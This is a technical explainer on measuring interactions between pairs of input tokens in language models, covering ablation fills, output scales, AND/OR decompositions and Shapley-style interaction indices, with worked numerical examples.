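Suppose the text is "She moved to Hong Kong" and the output score is 3 if the text names Hong Kong and 0 otherwise. If the replacements come from unrelated texts, replacing one word gives a string like "Hong table" or "window Kong". Replacing either word or both destroys the name, so the pair score is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +3. If the replacements are instead words that are likely in context, replacing one word almost always restores the name, because "Kong" is the likely word after "Hong" and "Hong" is the likely word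 before "Kong". Replacing both words gives some other destination, so the pair score is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3.

Both experiments use the same model and sentence and measure the same prediction. The positive score means that the model needs both words to identify the city, while the negative score means that either word can be recovered from the rest of the text. In Li and Janson's terms, unrelated replacements are a total ablation because they do not depend on the input. Replacements that fit the context are a partial ablation and can reveal the information the experimenter meant to remove.

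### Correlated tokens and the generalized Wick product

Most neighbouring words are correlated to some extent, and "Hong" and "Kong" are an extreme case. MacLeod and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, address the problem with a quantity called the generalized Wick product. Their example f(x, y) = xy, which has a simple pair score under fixed fills, also shows how the Wick product differs from ordinary resampling.

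Let μx and μy be the averages of x and y over a dataset. Resampling x alone and averaging the outputs gives μx·y, and resampling y alone gives x·μy. One of the two ways to resample both is to take x and y from two unrelated inputs. The outputs then average to μxμy, and the pair score is (x − μx)(y − μy), the same as if x and y were replaced with the fixed values μx and μy.

Taking both values from the same input preserves their correlation. The average is then μxμy + Cov(x, y), where the covariance Cov(x, y) is positive if x and y tend to be high together. The other three terms do not change, so the pair score becomes (x − μx)(y − μy) + Cov(x, y).

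The Wick product, which comes from probability theory and quantum physics, subtracts the covariance instead and equals (x − μx)(y − μy) − Cov(x, y). The generalized version, for any function of two inputs, starts with the intact output. It subtracts the average with x resampled, the average with y resampled, and the average with both resampled together, then adds twice the average with both resampled independently. If x and y are independent, resampling them together or independently gives the same average, and all three versions agree.

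With correlated inputs they can differ in sign. The following values assume averages of 0 and a covariance of 0.8.

| Input | Resampled independently | Resampled together | Wick product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = y = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.05 | −0.55 |
| x = y = 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Average over the dataset | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

Under either form of ordinary resampling, the pair's average score is positive only because x and y vary together. The Wick product always averages zero, so it measures how far the interaction on one input differs from the pair's average. A negative score such as the −0.55 for x = y = 0.5 therefore means that the joint contribution is smaller than usual, not that one variable can replace the other.

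The same calculation applies to words that don't fit together. Suppose a mismatch between two neighbouring words lowers the output score by 1 and the words have no other effect. The intact text scores 0. Resampling either word alone creates a mismatch, which lowers the score to −1. Resampling both independently also creates a mismatch, so the pair score is 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. Resampling them together, by copying two neighbouring words from another text, gives a matching pair, so the pair score is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +2. Keeping the replacements realistic doubles the false score because it removes the mismatch from the joint run but not from the single runs. The generalized Wick product gives 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 0 = 0.

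An idiom would still have a high Wick product, because few of the matching pairs from other texts are idioms with the same effect. The drawback is extra sampling, since the method needs averages over both independent and matching pairs, each with its own sampling error.

### Repeating the matrix with another fill

Every method of removal can create false scores, so it is safer to compute the interaction matrix with two or three fills and keep only the entries whose sign is the same in all of them. The fills should be likely to fail in different ways. Blank tokens, deletion of whole words and words resampled from other texts make a better set than zero and mean embeddings, which may both be far from any real token. The run on the intact input can be shared by all fills, so three matrices for a 50-token input take 1 + 3 × 1,275 = 3,826 runs, or more if a fill requires several samples.

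Agreement in sign is a weak test for small entries. If the signs were coin flips, a quarter of all entries would agree across three fills, or about 306 of the 1,225 pairs. The experimenter should therefore also set a minimum size for the entries to keep. If nearly all pairs have a similar positive score under one fill, that fill is probably doing damage everywhere, and each entry should be compared with the median score instead of zero.

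Two tokens can interact even if their score changes sign between fills. The score for "Hong" and "Kong" would change sign if one fill came from unrelated texts and another from the context, although both scores are large and each correctly measures the interaction under its own fill. When a large entry changes sign, it is therefore better to report it separately, with its score under each fill, than to drop it as noise.

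## Which output is scored

The same four runs can give a positive, zero or negative pair score, depending on which number the experimenter takes from the output. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.8 on the intact input, 0.4 when either token of a pair is ablated alone, and 0.2 when both are ablated. In probability, the pair score is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = +0.2. In log-probability, it is zero, because ablating each token halves the probability whether or not the other is present. In log-odds, the four values are 1.386, −0.405, −0.405 and −1.386, so the pair score is +0.81.

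All three calculations are correct. They differ because each output score has its own meaning of "no interaction".

| Output score | What a pair score of zero means |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | The joint drop in probability is the sum of the two single drops |
| Log-probability | If the single ablations multiply the probability by two factors, the joint ablation multiplies it by their product |
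| Log-odds | The same, for the odds p/(1 − p) |
| Raw logit | The changes in the token's own logit add up, whatever happens to the other logits |
| Difference between two logits | The factors multiply for the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities |
| Log-probability of a whole answer | The factors multiply for the probability of the entire answer |

Single-token ablation is less sensitive to this choice. Probability, log-probability and log-odds always rise and fall together, so all three rank tokens in the same order by how much the output drops when each is ablated. A pair score also depends on the relative sizes of the differences between four outputs (with neither token ablated, each ablated alone, and both ablated), and these vary with the scale.

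Other methods can depend on the scale even for single tokens. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients of a score along a path from an all-zeros input to the actual one. Over 120 questions, it ranked the prompt tokens by their importance to the same output token, scored as a logit, a log-probability and a probability. The rank correlations between the three versions were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings.

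### When a ceiling looks like redundancy

Suppose that the log-odds are 6 on the intact input, 3 with either token ablated, and 0 with both ablated. Each ablation lowers the log-odds by 3, so the pair is exactly additive on that scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.998, 0.953 and 0.5. Ablating one token lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points, but ablating both lowers it by almost 50. The pair score is about −0.41 in probability and about −0.60 in log-probability.

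The second token adds as much to the log-odds as the first, but it has little effect on the probability, which is already close to 1. This weak response to further evidence when a score is near its limit is called saturation. An experimenter who looked only at probabilities would call the two tokens redundant, since either one seems almost sufficient.

Log-probability has an upper limit of zero and no lower limit. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's outputs to its training data, shows that the gradient of the log-probability shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as p approaches 1, while the gradient of the log-odds does not vanish. At a probability of 0.99, a small change in log-odds changes the log-probability by only a hundredth as much. At 0.01 the two change almost equally, so the choice between them hardly matters for unlikely tokens. Probability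 itself changes little with log-odds when it is near either 0 or 1.

Log-odds has no upper or lower bound, but it can exaggerate differences that hardly affect the text. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 counts about as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.09. Log-odds also doesn't make every pair additive, as the halving example shows.

### Raw logits and logit differences

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax divides out the common factor. A raw logit can therefore show an interaction when the prediction doesn't change. If the target token's logit is 5, 7, 7 and 5 in the four runs, and every other logit shifts by the same amounts, the pair score is −4 although all four predictions are identical. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not control this shift. A raw logit can also miss a change in the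 prediction, for example when the target's logit stays at 5 in every run while another token's logit rises enough for that token to take most of the probability.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding interactions in long inputs, scores sentiment by the logit of the positive class. If a classifier has separate logits for "positive" and "negative", subtracting the negative logit from the positive one cancels any constant added to both and gives exactly the log-odds of "positive".

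The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This score suits questions about a choice between two continuations, such as which of two names GPT-2 will produce. Nguyen cites a 2022 study by Yin and Neubig, which found that explaining why a model chose one token rather than a specific alternative gave different and more interpretable results than explaining the chosen token alone.

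However, a logit difference between two names doesn't show how much probability they lose to other tokens. If ablation lowers their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.06 and 0.03, the logit difference stays at 0.69. The pair score for the logit difference equals the pair score for the first name's log-probability minus the pair score for the second name's. A positive value may therefore come entirely from the second name, so both scores are worth computing.

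### Scoring a generated answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The experimenter generates the answer once, from the intact input, and scores that same text in all four runs. Nguyen points out that generating a new answer after each ablation would measure something different.

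The pair score for the answer is the sum of the pair scores for its tokens, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. Kang and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens, as does *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Dividing doesn't change the signs or the ranking of the pairs within one answer. It makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but a strong interaction that affects only one token in a fifty-token answer is also divided by fifty.

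Earlier answer tokens can also replace information ablated from the prompt. If an answer names Paris twice, the model can copy the second "Paris" from the first, so most of the interaction may appear at the first mention. In Nguyen's experiment, tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total importance, slightly more than the question's 25%.

Saturation affects each answer token separately, so converting the whole answer's probability to log-odds doesn't remove it. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and each has log-odds of 6, 3, 3 and 0 in the four runs. The pair score is about −6.0 for the answer's log-probability and still −4.2 for its log-odds. The score is zero for the sum of the ten tokens' log-odds, but that sum doesn't correspond to the probability of the answer.

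*ContextCite* (2024) measures how much each source in a prompt contributes to a response. It uses the log-odds of the whole response because probabilities are confined to the range from 0 to 1, which makes them a poor target for a linear model. For long responses, the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability because the probability of the whole response is very small. For example, if a response has fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its probability is about 0.000014.

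### Removable and crossover interactions

Psychologists have argued over the same problem since at least the 1970s. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical memory experiment that measures recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls further in one of them. Recall rises with the quality of the stored information, but the shape of that curve is unknown, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves. With two of them the interaction in quality had the same direction as the interaction in recall, with one it disappeared, and with one it reversed.

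In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Only monotone transformations, which keep the scores in the same order, matter here. They cannot remove a crossover interaction, in which one factor changes the direction of the other's effect.

For a pair of tokens, the order of the four scores is enough to tell the two apart:

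- If the highest and lowest scores come from the intact run and the double ablation, or from the two single ablations, the interaction is removable.
- If the highest and lowest scores come from runs that differ by one token, it is a crossover.

To see why the rule works, suppose that the intact score is the highest and the double ablation the lowest. Replacing those two scores with 3 and 0, and the scores in between with 2 and 1 (or 1.5 each if they are equal), keeps the order and makes the pair score zero. Raising the 3 to 10 then makes the pair score positive, while lowering the 0 to −10 makes it negative. The sign of a removable interaction, like those in both numerical examples above, therefore depends on the scale.

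Now suppose instead that the intact score is the highest and the run without i is the lowest. The pair score can be written as

Δij = [f(x) − f(x∖j)] + [f(x∖ij) − f(x∖i)]

Both brackets are positive on every monotone scale, so the pair score is positive too. In general, a crossover interaction keeps its sign under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

Negation can produce a crossover. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose, with invented values, the probability of positive sentiment is 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.05 with "never" masked, 0.30 with "fails" masked, and 0.80 with both masked. The word "fails" raises the probability when "never" is present and lowers it when "never" is masked. The inputs with the highest and lowest probabilities differ only in whether "never" is masked, so this is a crossover. The pair score is +1.40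 in probability, +3.9 in log-probability and +8.1 in log-odds.

In an ideal AND pair, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and no monotone transformation can make them additive because equal scores must stay equal. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on an exact tie, which is hard to establish from data. A realistic AND pair might give 0.9, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001, and that interaction is removable. Two scores may also tie at 1 only because the software rounded different probabilities.

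The test also assumes that each score is a single number. An experimenter who samples the fill has to decide whether to average before or after changing the scale. For two samples with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −1.20. Switching between these two methods is not a monotone transformation, so it can change the order of the four scores.

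### One right scale or several

Some researchers hold that the right scale depends on the purpose of the study. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study by Gustavsson and colleagues. People exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk of people who had neither been exposed to asbestos nor smoked. The ratio was 21.7 for smoking alone and 43.1 for both. If the effects added, the ratio for both would be 30.9, and if they multiplied, it would be 221.3. The pair is therefore superadditive in risk, though not significantly so, and clearly subadditive in the logarithm of risk.

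The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. The additive scale suits that question because it measures the number of extra cancers. The result suggested that smoking adds about as many cases per thousand people exposed to asbestos as per thousand unexposed people, so a special programme seemed unnecessary.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. Probability is the right scale for predicting how many of 1,000 sampled replies will contain a certain word, and its ceiling at 1 reflects a real limit, since at most all 1,000 can contain it. Log-odds may be better for studying how the model combines evidence, because independent pieces of evidence for or against a hypothesis add up on that scale.

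Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that any scale is the proper one for claims about underlying processes. A psychological measure such as the speed of gathering evidence may itself depend nonlinearly on neural activity, so effects that add at one level may interact at another. They advise against interpreting removable interactions as facts about such processes, and suggest checking several plausible scales. Of 66 significant interactions they found in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, only four were clear crossovers. The same objection applies to transformers. Logits are the last of many stages of computation, so two tokens can have additive effects on them even if the tokens interacted in earlier layers.

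But Berrington de González and Cox warn that accepting only crossovers would overlook interesting and important interactions. For tokens, it would exclude the realistic AND pair, and most idioms along with it.

Genetics offers evidence for both sides. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 significant interactions between sex and polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Taking the logarithm of the trait made 23% of the interactions non-significant, and 46% became non-significant under at least one power transformation. For height, the p-value rose from 2 × 10⁻²⁹ to 0.09 on the logarithmic scale. This loss of significance was informative because it suggested that genetic effects on height multiply. Costantino and colleagues conclude that scale-independence is neither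 necessary nor sufficient for biological insight.

An interaction matrix limits the explanations more than a single pair does, because the same transformation has to account for every entry. *The geometry of G × E* proves that if effects are additive on one scale, a transformation that gets steadily steeper can create interactions in only one direction relative to the main effects. Among tokens that all raise the output, such a transformation could not produce both positive and negative pair scores. But the curve from log-odds to probability can produce both, because it is S-shaped.

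The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly defending different claims. The probability scale is enough for a claim about a word's probability, but a claim that the model has combined two words into a new meaning is more convincing if it holds on more than one scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using log-odds by default for outcomes between 0 and 1, and reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain.

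For token pairs this requires no extra runs. The realistic AND pair scores +0.88 in probability, +2.2 in log-probability and +4.5 in log-odds. The interaction therefore appears on all three of these common scales, though some other monotone transformation could still remove it.

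## How the other tokens change a pair's score

Changing the scale reuses the four outputs of a pair score, but changing the rest of the input requires four new runs and can give a quite different result. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", in which either adjective is enough to signal a negative review. If the output score is 1 when a classifier labels the review negative and 0 otherwise, the adjectives are an OR pair with a pair score of −1. If the review instead said "boring, tedious and disappointing", ablating "boring" and "disappointing" would leave "tedious", which is also enough. All four runs would then give 1, so the pair score Δij would be 0 even though the longer review contains more redundancy.

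A pair score is therefore always relative to a context, the set of other tokens that stay in place. Write f(T) for the output score when only the tokens in the set T are present and the fill stands in for all the others. For a context T that contains neither i nor j,

Δij(T) = f(T, i, j) − f(T, i) − f(T, j) + f(T)

In the pair score used so far, called the full-input score in the rest of this section, T contains every other token. At the other extreme, T is empty.

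### Removing from the full input or adding to an empty one

The full-input score comes from taking two tokens out of the intact text. The empty-context score comes from ablating the whole text and putting two tokens back. If the text has only two tokens, both scores use the same four runs. With three tokens, the two scores can differ, as the following rules show. Each rule treats the three tokens alike, so every pair has the same full-input score and the same empty-context score.

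| Rule | Output with 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens present | Full-input score | Empty-context score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one suffices | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| At least two needed | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| All three needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |

The review with three adjectives follows the "any one suffices" rule, and only the empty-context score detects its redundancy. "Take it easy", another of Li and Zhang's examples, is closer to "all three needed", because it means "calm down" only when all three words are present. Only the full-input score detects its synergy. Under "at least two needed", both scores are nonzero but have opposite signs.

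The same arithmetic applies to any number of interchangeable cues. The full-input score is +1 if the text has exactly as many cues as the model needs, −1 if it has one more than the model needs, and 0 if it has at least two more. The empty-context score is −1 if the model needs one cue, +1 if it needs two, and 0 if it needs three or more. So one should expect a blank full-input matrix when a language classifier is given a long French sentence, and a blank empty-context matrix for a four-word idiom.

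The zeros are correct, but each applies only to a narrow case. Removing the other two adjectives changes nothing while "tedious" is still in the review. This doesn't mean that the adjectives don't interact.

### AND terms

The gap between the two scores comes entirely from groups of three or more tokens. The four-token example earlier became a polynomial, with one coefficient for each product of tokens. In general, the coefficient for a group S is

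a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · f(L), summed over all subsets L of S

where |S| is the number of tokens in S. For a pair this is f(i, j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(∅), the empty-context score. For a triple it is the output with all three tokens, minus the three outputs with two tokens, plus the three with one, minus the output with none.

Mathematicians call this calculation the Möbius transform and its values Harsanyi dividends. Researchers who apply it to neural networks call the values AND interactions, because a(S) counts only when every token in S is present. For any set of tokens T, the AND interactions of all the groups inside T, including the empty group, add up to exactly f(T). Li and Zhang cite a proof that no other set of AND interactions does this.

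As in the four-token example, the terms that lack i or j cancel across the four runs. A group that contains both can contribute only to the run where both are present, and only if T includes its remaining tokens. So

Δij(T) = Σ a(S), summed over all groups S that contain i and j and otherwise only tokens from T

In the empty context, a pair's score includes only the interaction of the pair itself. In the full input, it sums the interactions of every group that contains both tokens. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) accordingly call the empty-context score a pure effect. They treat the full-input score, the co-Möbius transform, as the one that higher-order interactions influence most.

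With a, b and c equal to 1 for a present token and 0 for an ablated one, the three rules become:

- Any one suffices: a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc
- At least two needed: ab + ac + bc − 2abc
- All three needed: abc

The full-input score for tokens a and b is the sum of the coefficients of ab and abc. This gives −1 + 1 = 0, 1 − 2 = −1 and 0 + 1 = +1, as in the table.

The choice of context would matter much less if the terms for large groups were always negligible. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, report that such terms were usually close to zero in OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, three fairly small language models. This is only slightly reassuring for a full-input score, which adds up so many of these terms. Even in a ten-word input, 256 groups contain any given pair, and 255 of them have three or more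 members.

### OR terms

"Any one suffices" is a simple rule, but it takes seven AND terms to express for three tokens and 1,048,575 for twenty. OR interactions describe it more briefly. An OR term b(S) counts as soon as any token in S is present. With N for the set of all the tokens, Li and Zhang's formula for a nonempty group is

b(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · f(N without L), summed over all subsets L of S

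This starts from the full input and removes tokens, whereas the AND formula starts from nothing and adds them. For a pair it becomes

b(ij) = −[f(N) − f(N without i) − f(N without j) + f(N without i and j)] = −Δij

A pair's OR interaction is therefore its full-input score with the sign reversed. In the review with three adjectives, the OR term for the whole group is 1 and every other OR term is 0. So a full-input score of 0 means the pair has no OR term of its own, though it may belong to a larger group that has one.

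AND terms alone can reproduce every output, and so can OR terms alone. An output that requires all three tokens takes one AND term or seven OR terms, while an output that any one of them can produce takes one OR term or seven AND terms. The outputs alone therefore don't show whether a model combines its tokens by AND or by OR. To get a short description, Li and Zhang split the output for every ablated version of the input into an AND part and an OR part, and look for the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. Preferring a short description seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how the model combines its tokens. After such a split, the pair's OR term comes from the OR part alone and no longer has to equal −Δij.

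Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, apply the same split to language models. They compute the terms for a question alone and again with a premise in front of it, and use the changes to measure reasoning from the premise.

### Averaging over contexts

An interaction index avoids the choice of a single context by taking a weighted average of Δij(T) over all possible contexts. The three best-known indices differ only in the weights. For n tokens in total and a context of t tokens, the weight of each context is:

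| Index | Weight of one context | In the empty context, n = 3 | With the third token, n = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2ⁿ⁻² | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 2/(n · C(n − 1, t)) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Here t! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to t (with 0! = 1), and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t tokens from n − 1.

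The Shapley weights come from randomly ordering the other n − 2 tokens together with the pair i and j, which is treated as a single item. The context is the set of tokens that come before the pair. The pair is equally likely to be in any of the n − 1 positions, so every context size from 0 to n − 2 gets the same total weight, divided equally among the contexts of that size.

The Banzhaf weights are equal for all contexts, which is equivalent to keeping each of the other tokens independently with probability 1/2. Most contexts contain about half of the other tokens, so most of the weight goes to inputs with about half their tokens ablated. For a 50-token text, about 97% of the weight falls on contexts that keep between 17 and 31 of the other 48 tokens.

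The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, also uses a random ordering, but i and j stay separate. The context is the set of tokens that come before both. Each other token has only a one-in-three chance of coming before both, so this index favours small contexts. (These are the weights when the analysis stops at pairs. The index also has single-token terms, which are simply the effect of adding each token to an empty input.)

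In a 50-token text, the full-input score has a weight of about 2% in the Shapley index, 0.08% in the Shapley-Taylor index, and one part in 280 trillion in the Banzhaf index. These averages therefore mostly reflect the pair's scores in texts with many words missing.

For three tokens under "any one suffices", Δij is −1 in the empty context and 0 with the third token present. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices are both ½ · (−1) + ½ · 0 = −1/2, and the Shapley-Taylor index is ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 0 = −2/3. Under "all three needed", the two values of Δij are 0 and +1, so the Shapley and Banzhaf indices are both +1/2 and the Shapley-Taylor index is +1/3. All three indices are nonzero in both cases, whereas a single measurement of Δij would miss the redundancy in the full input and the synergy in the empty context.

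The Shapley and Banzhaf indices agree here only because the text is so short. Their difference shows in how much of one AND term each pair inside the group receives:

| Score | Group of 2 | Group of 3 | Group of 5 | Group of m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-input score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/(m − 1) |
| Banzhaf index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2ᵐ⁻² |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1 | 1/3 | 1/10 | 2/(m(m − 1)) |
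| Empty-context score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 for m > 2 |

A group of m tokens contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The Shapley-Taylor index splits the group's AND term equally among those pairs, while the full-input score credits the whole term to every pair.

### Which sums return the total output

All three indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition, but these conditions alone don't determine an index. The indices differ in the further property that each one guarantees.

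The Shapley index has a recursive property. The score for i and j equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. For "all three needed", these values are 1/2 and 0, so the score is 1/2. The Banzhaf index has the same property with Banzhaf values.

The Shapley-Taylor index instead satisfies efficiency, meaning that its single-token and pair terms together add up to f(N) − f(∅), the change in the output from the fully ablated text to the intact text. This change is 1 in both examples below.

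| Index | All three needed: single terms + pair terms | Any one suffices: single terms + pair terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley | 1 + 3/2 = 5/2 | 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 + 3/2 = 9/4 | 3/4 − 3/2 = −3/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The Shapley values of single tokens already add up to the total, so adding pair terms to them could preserve the total only if the pair terms summed to zero. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) point out in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that, for the Shapley-Taylor index, a token's Shapley value equals its single term plus half of each pair term that involves it. Under "any one suffices" this is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and under "all three needed" it is 0 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The Shapley values are the same, but the pair terms are negative in the first case and positive in the second.

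Subtracting half of each pair term from the two tokens' Shapley values makes the Shapley index efficient. *SHAP-IQ* describes n-Shapley values, which extend the index to larger groups and are also efficient. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the corrected single terms can have the wrong sign. Their example is a score in which each of three tokens adds 1 and all three together add a further c. They give the corrected term as 1 − c/3, but by their definition it is 1 + c/3 − c/2, or 1 − c/6. Their objection still holds, because the term is negative when c is above 6, even though each token alone raises the score by 1.

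Banzhaf scores are not guaranteed to add up to the total, but they do add up when tokens are merged. If two tokens are always kept or removed together, the merged unit's score with a third token is the sum of their separate scores with it, a property that Tsai and colleagues list as generalized 2-efficiency. This suits tokens well because a tokenizer can split one word into several pieces. Suppose that an output needs four tokens, two of which are pieces of one word. Each piece has a Banzhaf score of 1/4 with a third token. Treating the word as one unit leaves an AND of three, and the word's score is 1/2, the sum of the scores for its pieces. The Shapley scores are 1/3 for each piece but 1/2 for the word, so the word's total Shapley score depends on how the tokenizer splits it. The full-input scores are 1 for each piece and 1 for the word.

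### What averaging can hide

Averaging over contexts finds interactions that a single context misses, but the contexts are not equally relevant. Tsai and colleagues give an example with eleven players in which a few very small contexts distort the result. A task needs at least two people, each participant adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair of participants reduces it by p through poor cooperation. With p = 0.1, the interaction between any two people is −0.1 when at least two others are present and −1.1 when only one other is. With nobody else present it is +1.9, because the second person makes the task possible.

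The Shapley index averages these to 0, and the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives more weight to small contexts, is +0.1. Neither reflects the poor cooperation in nearly every team. The Banzhaf index is −0.11, since teams of two are a tiny share of all possible teams. Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, gives −0.09. It is efficient like the Shapley-Taylor index, but it puts the most weight on middle-sized contexts. The plain full-input score takes four runs and gives exactly the right value, −0.1.

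The problem is probably worse for text, because the smallest contexts are also the least natural inputs. The model's response to a nearly empty input can therefore determine whether an average score is positive or negative. The full-input score measures more directly what two words do in a particular text, while an average measures more broadly how the model combines them as other tokens are added or removed.

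Scores with opposite signs can also cancel. Under "at least two needed", the scores of +1 and −1 give a Shapley index and a Banzhaf index of 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues use such majority rules to argue for their own index, which gives +1/3. But their index also gives +1/3 under "all three needed", and its single-token terms are 0 in both cases. It therefore cannot distinguish a text with a spare cue from a text without one, whereas the full-input scores are −1 and +1 respectively.

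Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, avoid cancellation by squaring the pair score in the full input and in the empty context, then averaging the two squares, apart from a scaling factor. They note that averaging over every context would be more thorough, but the number of contexts doubles with each added token. They expect to lose little by using only two, because a blank token has no meaning and so should rarely interact with real ones. Squaring discards the sign, so "any one suffices" and "all three needed" both score 1/2.

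Measuring a pair in only two contexts can also miss an interaction completely, even without a special combination of blanks and words. Suppose a classifier needs three cues, the text contains five, and the pair is two of them. The pair's full-input score is 0 because the other three cues are enough, and its empty-context score is 0 because two cues are not enough. Tsang and colleagues' detector therefore gives 0. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices are also 0. All three measures miss the interaction, although it occurs in six of the pair's eight possible contexts.

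Averaging separately for each context size avoids this. In the example, the averages with zero, one, two and three other cues present are 0, +1, −1 and 0, so the pair is synergistic when one other cue is present and redundant when two are. The Shapley index is the mean of these four numbers. An experimenter who computes it this way already has the separate averages, and can check whether a zero means the pair really doesn't interact or whether a large value comes only from nearly empty inputs.

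## Cost, sampling and error

An interaction matrix for a long text of n tokens takes about n²/2 runs. A 1,000-token text takes exactly 500,501 runs, or about 83 minutes at 100 runs per second. Covering every context takes one run for each subset of the tokens, or 2ⁿ runs in total. That is about a million runs for a 20-token sentence, and a 50-token sentence would take more than 350,000 years at the same speed.

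### Cheap ways to cut the number of runs

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to ablate larger units. If the 1,000 tokens form 50 sentences, a matrix of sentence pairs takes only 1,276 runs. But ablating whole sentences can't separate an interaction between two words in the same sentence from the rest of that sentence's drop. The score for two sentences also adds up the AND interactions of every token group with members in both, so synergy between one pair of words can cancel redundancy between another. Grouping the pieces of a word loses much less information, because the interaction between "Element" and "s" is rarely of interest.

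The experimenter can also screen the tokens first by ablating each of the 1,000 tokens alone, keeping the 50 with the largest drops, and measuring the 1,225 pairs among them, for 2,226 runs in total. This screen keeps AND pairs but removes OR pairs, the clearest cases of redundancy, because ablating either token of an OR pair alone causes no drop. Measuring only pairs of tokens at most ten places apart would avoid this problem, but it would take about 10,000 double ablations and miss all long-distance interactions.

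*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning on example answers changes a model's interactions, argues that a small set of salient inputs is often enough to estimate the distribution of interactions stably. That may be true, since a distribution can stay roughly the same when many pairs are left out. However, a screen that never tested two particular words together cannot show that they do not interact.

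An experimenter can estimate the Banzhaf interaction index by sampling contexts at random. For each sample, the experimenter keeps each token with probability 1/2 and runs the model on the masked input. For a given pair, the experimenter then multiplies the output by +1 if both tokens are present or both are absent, and by −1 otherwise. Four times the average of these signed outputs estimates the index, and the same masked inputs can be used for every pair. If the experimenter subtracts the mean output before applying the signs, the standard error is about 4s/√m, where m is the number of masks and s is the standard deviation of the outputs across masks. With 10,000 masks, the standard error is about 0.04s.

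The Shapley index is harder to estimate this way. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the variance when all context sizes are equally likely. The bound grows in proportion to n/m for pairs, so a text twice as long may need twice as many masks, and in proportion to n²/m for triples.

### Regression on random masks

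Random masks can also supply the data for a regression. The experimenter approximates each output as the sum of a constant, a coefficient for each token present and a coefficient for each pair of tokens present, choosing the coefficients that minimise squared error. Tsai and colleagues define two indices in this way.

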